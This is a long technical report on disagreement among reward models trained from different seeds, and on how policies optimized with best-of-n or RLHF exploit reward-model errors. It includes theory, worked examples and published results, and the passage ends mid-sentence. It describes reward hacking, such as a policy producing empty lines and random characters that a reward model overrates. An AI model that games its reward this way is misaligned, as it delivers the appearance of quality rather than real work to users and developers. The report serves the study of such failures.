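# Disagreement among reward models trained from different seeds, and how policies exploit it

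## How reward models are trained and where random seeds enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. The language model, called the policy, is then trained to raise its score. Both models normally start from a base model, which has been trained to continue text from a very large corpus but has not yet been trained on human preferences.

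Every stage of reward model training uses random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called the random seed. Two reward models that differ only in seed do about equally well on preference comparisons held out from training, yet they can score an optimized policy's answers quite differently. The policy usually trains against only one of them, so it can learn to exploit that model's errors.

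### From a preference pair to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. Models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

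The record of that choice contains a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, with no score or reason for the preference. GPT-4's answer names the right president, but it is also longer and more cautious, and the label would be the same whichever of these led the rater to choose it.

To get scores out of such choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If each strength is the exponential of a score, $p = e^r$, the chance that people prefer answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ becomes

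$$P(y_2 \text{ beats } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training looks for the reward model under which the choices people actually made were most probable, so it maximizes the average log-probability over the dataset $D$:

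$$J(r) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

The training objective for this pair is −0.13 if the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer two points above the other answer, and −2.13 if it scores it two points below. Pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore change the weights most.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build a reward model by adding a small linear layer, the scoring head, to a language model. The head converts the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers that encodes the text, into a single score. Most developers make only one pass through the comparisons, because further passes tend to cause overfitting.

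### The constant that the comparisons leave open

Only the difference between two scores appears in $J$. Take any quantity $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every score for that prompt:

$$\big[r(x,y^+) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the training objective $J$ unchanged, because the constant cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. One reward model might therefore score every answer about South Africa near 0 and another might score them all near 50, and the preference data could not distinguish the two models.

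Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores does no harm when the model is used alone, because ranking answers to the same prompt needs only score differences. It can change the ranking when several models' scores are combined. Suppose model 1 gives answers A and B scores of 0.5 and 1.0, while model 2 gives them 2.0 and 0.2. If we take the lower of the two scores for each answer, A wins by 0.5 to 0.2. Adding 5 to both of model 2's scores changes none of its comparisons, but the minimum is then 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so B wins. If we take the mean instead, A leads by 0.65 both before and after the change.

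Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, the central controlled study of seeds in reward models, ran into this because they wanted to combine scores by median and minimum as well as by mean. Their fix is a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

$$J_{\text{reg}}(r) = J(r) - \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2\big].$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, the penalty pushes the two scores toward equal and opposite values, which determines $C(x)$. The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, but it should be a minus sign because training maximizes the objective. A reward model trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary agrees with its source, has no free constant and so does not need the penalty.

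### Two ways to use a reward model

The simpler use is best-of-n, which changes no weights. The policy samples $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. A larger $n$ raises the top score and moves the output further from the policy's usual output. The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)\big)$ over answers from the new policy $\pi$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

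Many papers give the KL divergence for best-of-n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for $n=4$, 1.84 for $n=16$ and 3.17 for $n=64$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, not an equality. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better answer unless all $n$ draws give the worse one, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. The divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is very improbable relative to $n$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same bound by another route. A chart that uses the formula to place best-of-n can therefore overstate, but not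 understate, how far the output moved.

RLHF changes the policy's weights. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is usually a model that has already learned from example answers. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away from it. This problem has an exact solution, which Beirami and colleagues give:

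$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

If one answer to a prompt scores a single point higher than another, the optimal policy at $\lambda = 1$ multiplies its odds relative to the other answer by about 2.7. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, and at $\lambda = 0.01$ it has 44 digits. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore raises the reward-model score and moves the policy further from its start. Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarization policies at values from 0.01 to 0.5. Real training, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), works in small steps and may not reach the optimum, but changing $\lambda$ shifts the policy in the same direction. The constant $C(x)$ drops out of the optimal policy too, because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor.

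The penalty limits how far the policy can move to obtain a mistaken reward, but it leaves the reward model's errors in place. It also penalizes a real improvement equally when it requires as large a move.

### What a seed fixes at each stage

In pretraining, the seed determines the network's initial weights and the text it trains on. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the seed within each size. No model completed a full pass through the corpus, so each trained on a different sample of text from the same distribution. Such experiments are expensive, so most researchers who vary seeds start from one published base model and don't vary the pretraining seed.

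The fine-tuning seed controls less than the pretraining seed. It sets the initial weights of the scoring head, the order of the comparisons and, where developers use it, dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of an early OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, builds the reward model from an already fine-tuned policy and draws the head's weights from a normal distribution. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, whose hidden state has 4,096 entries, the head has about 4,096 random weights, while the billions of other weights start out the same for every fine-tuning seed.

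Pipelines differ in their use of dropout. Eisenstein and colleagues used a rate of 0.05 on their two preference datasets. Huang and colleagues turned it off everywhere. With dropout on, the policy assigns the same token different probabilities on different passes, which makes the KL penalty unreliable, and they turned it off for the reward model for consistency. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, also sets dropout to zero for reward models. In pipelines without dropout, the fine-tuning seed determines only the head's initial weights and the data order.

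Policy training also depends on a random seed, which determines the order of the prompts and which answers the policy samples. The reward model scores only sampled answers, so two runs against the same reward model can expose different errors in it. Huang and colleagues ran all of their training stages under four seeds at three model sizes, which is a good test of whether the whole pipeline is repeatable. But because every other stage changed along with the reward model, a difference between two final policies can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

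### Underspecification

This randomness matters because the preference data do not completely determine the reward model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this situation its current name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because the held-out test gives no reason to pick one over another.

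Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ the average length of an infection. Early case counts determine only this growth rate, so many combinations of $\beta$ and $D$ fit them equally well, and the resulting forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. The data also leave the constant $C(x)$ undetermined, but it never changes the ranking of answers to a prompt. The ambiguity in the president example is more serious. "Score correct answers highly", "score long answers highly" and "score cautious answers highly" all fit the pair, but they give conflicting scores when a policy writes something long, cautious and wrong.

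D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary held-out ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Underspecification shows in the spread of accuracy across seeds, which grew more than twentyfold on the pixelated photographs. The group's overall fall from 75.9% to 19.7% is a separate effect. It could have happened even if every seed had produced the same classifier, because pixelated photographs are hard and the training set had not prepared any of the models for them. The spread also depends on the kind of damage. Changing the brightness instead lowered accuracy to 60.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. A model can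 therefore be off-distribution, with inputs unlike its training data, without its seed mattering much.

Picking the seed with the best held-out accuracy doesn't ensure that a reward model will be accurate on other kinds of input. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends training with several seeds to get the best final performance, which is sensible for the performance the evaluation measures. But among the 50 image classifiers, accuracy on clean photographs had no detectable correlation with accuracy on corrupted ones.

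The same paper has a language experiment closer to reward models. The researchers pretrained BERT, a 340-million-parameter language model, from five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human similarity ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested, for many professions, whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between those leanings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed contributed to the variation. The experiment shows that seeds can matter off-distribution, but these were small models from 2020 and nobody was optimizing against them, so it doesn't show how much seeds matter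 once a policy is searching for high scores.

### Overoptimization and two sorts of error

Overoptimization is optimization past the point where a higher reward-model score still means better answers, so the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports a crude case. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy quickly learned to produce empty lines, random characters and unfinished words, which the reward model scored highly, and the KL divergence spiked. After the researchers rescaled the rewards to steady the training, the policy learned slowly and its summaries did not improve.

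To identify the type of error, we need to know whether another reward model, fine-tuned on the same comparisons from a different seed, would have scored blank lines as highly. We can't determine that from one reward model.

Suppose five reward models, trained from different seeds, score answers to the earlier question about South Africa's president. If the policy answers, "Ramaphosa, Ramaphosa, and a very good morning to Pretoria," one model gives it 2.3 and the other four score it below zero. The 2.3 is a seed-specific error, meaning that it changes when the reward model is retrained from another seed. If the policy instead answers, "Great question! South Africa has a rich political history and its leadership has changed several times, so it is wise to consult a current and reliable source," all five models score it above 1.5 even though it names no president, because longer and more careful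 answers usually won in their training data. This is a shared error. Comparing the five models' scores exposes the seed-specific error but not the shared one, which takes a human reader or a judge with different training to catch.

Whether reward models share an error can depend on which seeds differ between them. Five reward models built on the same base model may all make a mistake inherited from it. If the pretraining seed also varies, they may no longer share that mistake.

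## Theory: why optimizing against one reward model selects its errors

Picking the highest-scoring of several answers favors good answers, but it also favors answers that the reward model overrates. The fraction of the score gain that is real depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from quality rather than error. If we split the error by its source, we can work out how much of the false gain we could detect with another reward model.

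### Four parts of a score

Imagine a developer who pretrains a great many base models and fine-tunes each of them into a great many reward models, always on the same preference data. The reward model with pretraining seed $i$ and fine-tuning seed $j$ gives an answer the score

$$r_{ij}(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y) + p_i(x,y) + f_{ij}(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the answer's true quality, on the same scale as the scores. The average score over all these reward models is $q+b$, so $b$ is the shared error. The pretraining-seed error $p_i$ is how much reward models built on base model $i$ differ, on average, from $q+b$, and the rest is the fine-tuning-seed error $f_{ij}$. In the South African example, the one high score for the greeting to Pretoria comes from $p_i$ or $f_{ij}$, while the high scores that all five models give the evasive answer come from $b$.

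Each part has a variance over the answers that the starting policy writes to one prompt. Subtracting the prompt's average score first removes the constant $C(x)$.

The two seed errors average to zero across seeds for every answer, so they have no systematic relation to quality. The shared error $b$ can be correlated with quality $q$. For example, if careful answers are usually better and every reward model overrates carefulness, $b$ and $q$ rise together. For simplicity, the calculation below treats all four parts as uncorrelated.

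### The correlation rule

Let reward models A and B score the same answers. Their scores are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, equal variance $s^2$ and correlation $\rho$. B's score then splits into a part that follows A's and a remainder $u$:

$$r_B = \rho\, r_A + u.$$

For jointly Gaussian scores, $u$ is independent of $r_A$ and has mean zero. Now draw $n$ answers independently and keep the one with the highest $r_A$. That choice depends only on A's scores, so $u$ still averages zero for the chosen answer. Writing $\kappa_n$ for the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, the expected scores of the chosen answer are

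$$\mathbb{E}[r_A] = s\,\kappa_n, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r_B] = \rho\, s\,\kappa_n.$$

B's score rises only $\rho$ times as much as A's. If the four parts are uncorrelated, $\rho$ is the variance of the parts that A and B share, divided by $s^2$.

The same logic applies to true quality, except that quality varies less than the score, so the fraction is the slope $\mathrm{Var}(q)/s^2$. The correlation between quality and score is the square root of that slope, so using the correlation here would overstate the real gain.

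This result is old and has several names. Animal breeders use it to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the version for true quality, with all the error in a single noise term.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive and test the Gaussian formula for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best on a small set of questions. They picked winners on one part of a 600-question set and measured each winner's lead over its competitors on the rest. The formula predicted what share of the lead on the selection questions was real, with an average error of 0.064. When winners were picked on 16 questions, that share ranged from 1% to 51% across nine settings. The formula overestimated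 the share where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because such effects are far from Gaussian. The errors came from small question sets, not different seeds, so the experiment supports the selection arithmetic but gives no value of $\rho$ for reward models.

### A worked example with 64 answers

Suppose true quality has variance 0.60, the shared error 0.15, the pretraining-seed error 0.15 and the fine-tuning-seed error 0.10, which are invented numbers that give the score a variance of 1. One reward model ranks 64 answers, and we keep the one it scores highest. The expected maximum of 64 standard normal draws is about 2.34, which gives the following average gains over a randomly chosen answer.

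| What we measure on the chosen answer | Variance in common with the ranking model | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the ranking model | 1.00 | 2.34 |
| Score from a model with the same pretraining seed | 0.90 | 2.11 |
| Score from a model with another pretraining seed | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| True quality | 0.60 | 1.40 |

The ranking model's score overstates the improvement by 0.94. Rescoring the answer with a model from another fine-tuning seed reveals 0.23 of that. Rescoring with a model from another pretraining seed reveals about 0.58, but the new score is still about 0.35 too high because both models have the same shared error, and the selection favored answers for which that error is large. From the scores alone, a developer could estimate the two seed variances but could not divide the remaining 0.75 into quality and shared error.

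A held-out test does not reveal this problem, because every reward model in the example ranks two random answers correctly by quality 78% of the time, whatever its seeds. Two models with different pretraining seeds agree on 77% of such pairs.

As the number of answers $n$ grows, the real improvement in quality and the score's overstatement of it grow in the same proportion. With 4 answers, the expected maximum score is 1.03, of which 0.62 is real improvement and 0.41 is error. With 16 answers, it is 1.77, of which 1.06 is real improvement and 0.71 is error.

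### How large the overstatement can get

The correlation rule needs Gaussian scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a bound that assumes less. Write the score to be maximized as true quality, plus an offset $o(x)$ that is the same for every answer to the prompt, plus an error $z$. If $K$ is the number of answers, the chosen answer satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score} - \text{true quality}\big] \le o(x) + \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

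The theorem holds for one prompt at a time, with candidates from a fixed distribution. The errors must average zero over that distribution and must be sub-Gaussian, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tz}\big] \le e^{t^2 v/2} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This condition requires large errors to be at least as rare as under a Gaussian of variance $v$. For Gaussian errors, $v$ is the error variance, but for other errors it can be larger, and measuring the variance doesn't establish that the condition holds. The candidates need not be independent of one another, and the errors may depend on quality in any way.

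The proof is short. The overstatement, leaving the offset aside, is the chosen answer's error, which can't exceed the largest error among the $K$ candidates. For any $t>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\max_k z_k \le \frac{1}{t}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,e^{t z_k} \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{tv}{2},$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$.

In the worked example the error variance is 0.40, so the bound for 64 answers is 1.82, about twice the actual overstatement of 0.94. Part of the gap comes from the formula $\sqrt{2\log K}$, which gives 2.88 for the expected maximum of 64 independent standard Gaussians, when the correct value is 2.34. With variance 0.40, the largest of 64 such errors averages 1.48. The rest of the gap arises because the answer with the largest error often isn't the one with the highest score. If all 64 answers were equally good,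 the highest score would go to the answer with the largest error, and the overstatement would be 1.48.

Afrin and Shihab also bound the quality lost by picking the highest-scoring candidate instead of the truly best one. The loss is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, or 3.65 in the example. The actual loss there is 0.41, because perfect selection would raise quality by 1.81 and selection by score raises it by 1.40. In their own Gaussian simulations, the loss never exceeded 12% of the bound. The bound is therefore too loose to estimate how much quality a particular search will lose, but it shows that the average loss can grow only slowly with $K$.

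The theorem also holds for searches that choose each candidate after seeing earlier scores, provided the errors stay centered and sub-Gaussian given everything seen so far. A policy in training can easily violate this condition, because each update moves it toward answers that have scored high. Afrin and Shihab exclude the case where the condition fails.

### The same rule in RLHF

The optimal RLHF policy is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\lambda}$. If scores under the starting policy are Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the new distribution of scores follows from completing the square:

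$$e^{-r^2/(2s^2)}\,e^{r/\lambda} \;\propto\; e^{-(r-s^2/\lambda)^2/(2s^2)}.$$

The result is the same bell curve moved up by $s^2/\lambda$. Answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the policies equals the divergence between the two bell curves:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(s^2/\lambda)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{s^2}{2\lambda^2}.$$

Eliminating $\lambda$ gives a score gain of $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that no policy can gain more at a given KL divergence if scores under the starting policy are sub-Gaussian with parameter $s^2$.

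The reweighting, like the ranking, uses only the score from the reward model used in training, so the same correlation rule applies. At $\lambda = 0.1$ in the worked example, that score rises by 10. The score from a model with the same pretraining seed rises by 9, the score from a model with another pretraining seed rises by 7.5, and true quality rises by 6. Lowering $\lambda$ increases all four numbers by the same factor. In the Gaussian model, true quality therefore never falls, however hard the policy optimizes, unless a shared error opposes quality so strongly that higher scores already indicate worse answers under the starting policy. A held-out test would catch that.

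In theory, RLHF also needs slightly less KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. A gain of 2.34 requires a KL divergence of 2.74 with RLHF, against about 3.17 for the best of 64. In practice, however, Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with PPO moved much further from their starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect the score, and the formula for the optimum doesn't include this drift.

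The Gaussian assumption is the weak point. Under it, a score 10 standard deviations above the mean would occur about once in $10^{23}$ answers from the starting policy. No held-out set includes scores that high, so nobody has checked whether score relates to quality there as it does near the mean.

### When true quality stops rising or falls

Let $\theta = 1/\lambda$ stand for the strength of optimization. Differentiating the optimal policy's average quality gives

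$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[q] = \mathrm{Cov}_\theta(q, r),$$

where the covariance is over the answers that the policy currently writes. Under the Gaussian model it stays at its starting value, 0.60 in the example. In general it changes as the answers change. If it drops to zero, quality levels off, and quality falls only when the covariance turns negative.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the leveling off. In their setup each possible answer has an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and carries no information about the others. The gain in true reward therefore cannot exceed

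$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Past a KL divergence of roughly $\log(pM)$, further movement can't raise this ceiling. More data raises it slowly. If $p$ were 1%, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the limit set by the data from about $2.3\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$.

Their experiment treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. The highest true reward that best-of-n reached grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted. For the smallest model, though, $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990, against 0.992 for $\sqrt{\log M}$), so the data support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula.

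Optimization lowers quality only if some kind of bad answer scores well. In the worked example, one answer in 10,000 from the starting policy might have a peculiar format that the reward model scores at 5 although its quality is −2, while all other answers behave as before. Under the starting policy, this format lowers the covariance between score and quality by only about 0.001, and a held-out set of 5,000 pairs would contain about one such answer.

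Quality still rises by 1.38 with best-of-64 and by 1.57 with 1,000 answers. With 10,000 answers, the format usually appears, and when it does it is nearly always selected, so average quality is 0.41 below the starting policy's. RLHF has the same problem. At $\lambda=1$, the optimal policy uses the format in fewer than 1% of its answers and quality rises by 0.58. At $\lambda=0.4$, it uses the format in 54% of them and quality falls by 0.39. A reward model from another seed would reveal the problem only if the high score were seed-specific.

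*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a similar case for treatment decisions. The predictive model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the historical data come from randomized treatments, and the analysts use a separate sample to evaluate the result. Yet the treatment with the best predicted outcome achieves nothing, because it lies where data are sparse and the model is wrong. The example is artificial, but it shows that choosing the option with the highest prediction can fail even when the model is accurate on average.

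Gao and colleagues observed such a fall in language models. A 6-billion-parameter reward model played the part of the human raters and labeled data for smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the true score for best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

which peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, with its peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a peak the hacking threshold.

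The Gaussian model predicts a straight line in $d$, so it can account for $\alpha$ but not for $\beta$. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to reward models failing on answers unlike their training data, and it shrank steadily as the reward models got larger. The fitted values come from GPT-3-era models from 2022 and should not be applied to current ones. The argument that Gaussian noise cannot bend the curve downward doesn't depend on model size.

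Repeated selection can also lower quality, even with Gaussian errors, if most new candidates are worse than the version they would replace. Hu and Tang analyze the extreme case where all proposals are equally harmful. The loop then accepts a proposal only when measurement error makes it look better, so every accepted change shows a measured gain while actual performance drifts down. In their experiments, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements. The decline appeared in exploratory runs but did not recur in the pre-registered ones, which reused the same questions at every step. They suggest that a version chosen partly by luck keeps its inflated score on those questions, which makes it harder for a worse version to replace it.

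### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality.

A policy can raise its average score by writing an extreme answer very rarely. Suppose the starting policy's answers score above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A policy that writes an answer scoring above a million once in every 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least about 10. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.0003, so a KL penalty does almost nothing to discourage it. If the score were Gaussian with unit variance, the same gain would require a KL divergence of 50. Users would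 see no improvement, since 99,999 answers in 100,000 are unchanged.

Kwa and colleagues obtain a related result for a simpler search that accepts any answer scoring above a cutoff. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, raising the cutoff far enough returns average quality to its level before selection, because nearly every accepted answer passed because of its error. If error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps growing as the cutoff rises.

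The error's independence from quality matters as much as its tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of quality. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 get Gaussian errors with variance 4, and all other answers get accurate scores. A very high cutoff then admits mostly mediocre answers with large positive errors. Direct calculation gives an average quality of 0.74 at a cutoff of 1 and 0.32 at a cutoff of 4. Average quality then rises slowly toward 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better mediocre answers need smaller errors to pass. The example still shows that light-tailed, unbiased errors are not enough to keep quality rising as the cutoff increases.

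The real reward models tested so far appear to produce light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. For random strings of tokens, the shape of Starling's score distribution was less clear, while a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model's scores were normally distributed.

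They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed. Both reward models are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

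Kwa and colleagues therefore attribute the declines that Gao and colleagues measured to a dependence between error and quality, in which answers with high error may have features that also make them worse. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones did not.

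## Reward models that differ only in seed, compared on the same answers

The correlation rule uses the correlation $\rho$ between two reward models' scores to predict how much of a gain in one model's score will also appear in the other's. Measuring $\rho$ for a change of seed requires reward models that differ only in seed and score the same answers. The most complete set of such models described in this report is from Eisenstein and colleagues in December 2023, and its largest models have 3 billion parameters.

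### Twenty-five reward models for each task and size

Fine-tuning each of the five T5 pretrainings five times, at each of the three sizes, produced 25 reward models per task and size, or 225 over three tasks. Each of the 25 shares its pretraining seed with four others and differs from the remaining 20 in both seeds. Because the pretraining seed changed both the initial weights and the sample of text, the experiment can't separate their effects.

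For TL;DR, the reward models were trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For Helpfulness, they were trained on choices between an assistant's possible replies, using half of a 44,000-example dataset (the other half was used for the policy). For XSum/NLI, they were trained to predict whether one text follows from another, using labels on single examples, so that they could score a summary's faithfulness to its article. The table gives average validation accuracy, in percent, with the standard deviation across the 25 models.

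| Size | TL;DR | Helpfulness | XSum/NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

The seed hardly affects accuracy. Two 3-billion-parameter TL;DR models differing only in seed would usually score within a point or so of each other. The researchers used the validation set to choose the best checkpoint from each run, which probably made the runs look a little more alike.

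Equally accurate models can still disagree often, though. Two models that are each right on 71.4% of pairs would agree on only about 43% of them if they never made the same mistake, and on 100% if they made all the same mistakes. We can't determine the actual figure from accuracy alone.

### One model's best answer, scored by the others

The more informative test uses best-of-n. For TL;DR, the policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, trained on human-written summaries. It wrote $n$ summaries of each post, one reward model ranked them, and the other reward models scored the top-ranked summary. The results below are for reward models with 3 billion parameters, averaged over all choices of the ranking model. The last two columns, calculated here from the published averages, give the other models' score gain over a random summary as a share of the ranking model's gain.

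| $n$ | Score from the ranking model | Same pretraining seed | Other pretraining seed | Share confirmed, same | Share confirmed, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 | | |
| 2 | 1.309 | 1.245 | 1.159 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1.780 | 1.663 | 1.513 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 2.449 | 2.256 | 2.023 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

With 64 summaries, the score rises by 2.208 under the ranking model, by 1.958 under models that share its pretraining seed, and by 1.676 under models with a different pretraining seed.

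If scores are jointly Gaussian with equal variance, the shares in the last two columns estimate $\rho$. They also imply that about 11% of a score's variance comes from the fine-tuning seed and 13% from the pretraining seed, while the remaining 76% is common to all 25 models. The earlier worked example used invented variances of 10%, 15% and 75%, which are close to these estimates. As in that example, the common part mixes true quality with shared error.

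The gap between the ranking model and models with another pretraining seed widens 3.5-fold, from 0.150 at $n=2$ to 0.532 at $n=64$. The ranking model's own gain also grows 3.5-fold, so the other models' gain stays at 76% of it. The last doubling, from 32 summaries to 64, adds 0.195 to the ranking model's score and 0.146, or 75% as much, to the others'. At this size, then, the gap widens almost entirely because of harder selection on a disagreement that was already there at $n=2$, rather than because the models disagree more about high-scoring summaries.

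The results for the other five combinations of size and preference task are less clear-cut. The share confirmed by models with another pretraining seed falls by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points between $n=2$ and the largest $n$. If it had stayed at its $n=2$ value, the final gap would have been 8% to 16% smaller. So disagreement grows somewhat among the highest-scoring answers, but this growth explains only a small part of the gap.

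The scores aren't exactly Gaussian. Going from 2 draws to 64 multiplies the expected maximum of Gaussian draws by 4.15, but the ranking model's gain grew only 3.5-fold, so very high scores were rarer than a Gaussian would produce. The correlation rule still works here because it requires only that model B's expected score rise in proportion to model A's. The constant share suggests that this proportionality holds at least up to the best of 64.

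The published scores also let us express the effect of changing the seed as a number of samples. When one reward model picks the best of 64 summaries, a model with a different pretraining seed gives that summary 2.349 on average. A model gives its own pick 2.157 when choosing from 8 summaries and 2.449 when choosing from 16. By a model's own scores, then, a pick from 64 summaries by a reward model with a different pretraining seed is about as good as its own pick from 13.

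All of these are averages without error bars. Each model size had only five pretraining runs, so the 76% figure depends on ten pairs, however many times the researchers fine-tuned each run.

### How often two models pick the same answer

Eisenstein and colleagues also counted how often two reward models ranked the same answer first. Given 64 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models ranked the same one first 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time if they didn't. Choosing at random would give 1.6%.

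An agreement rate of 26% on the best answer is consistent with a score correlation of 0.76 because the top scores are close together. In 64 Gaussian draws, the best leads the second best by only 0.38 standard deviations on average. At a correlation of 0.76, the part of model B's score that can't be predicted from model A's has a standard deviation of 0.65 for each answer, and 0.92 for the difference between two answers. Model B therefore reverses model A's top two almost four times in ten, and it can also prefer one of the many other answers that score close behind them.

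With only two summaries to choose from, the Gaussian assumption gives an exact prediction. Two models pick the same one with probability

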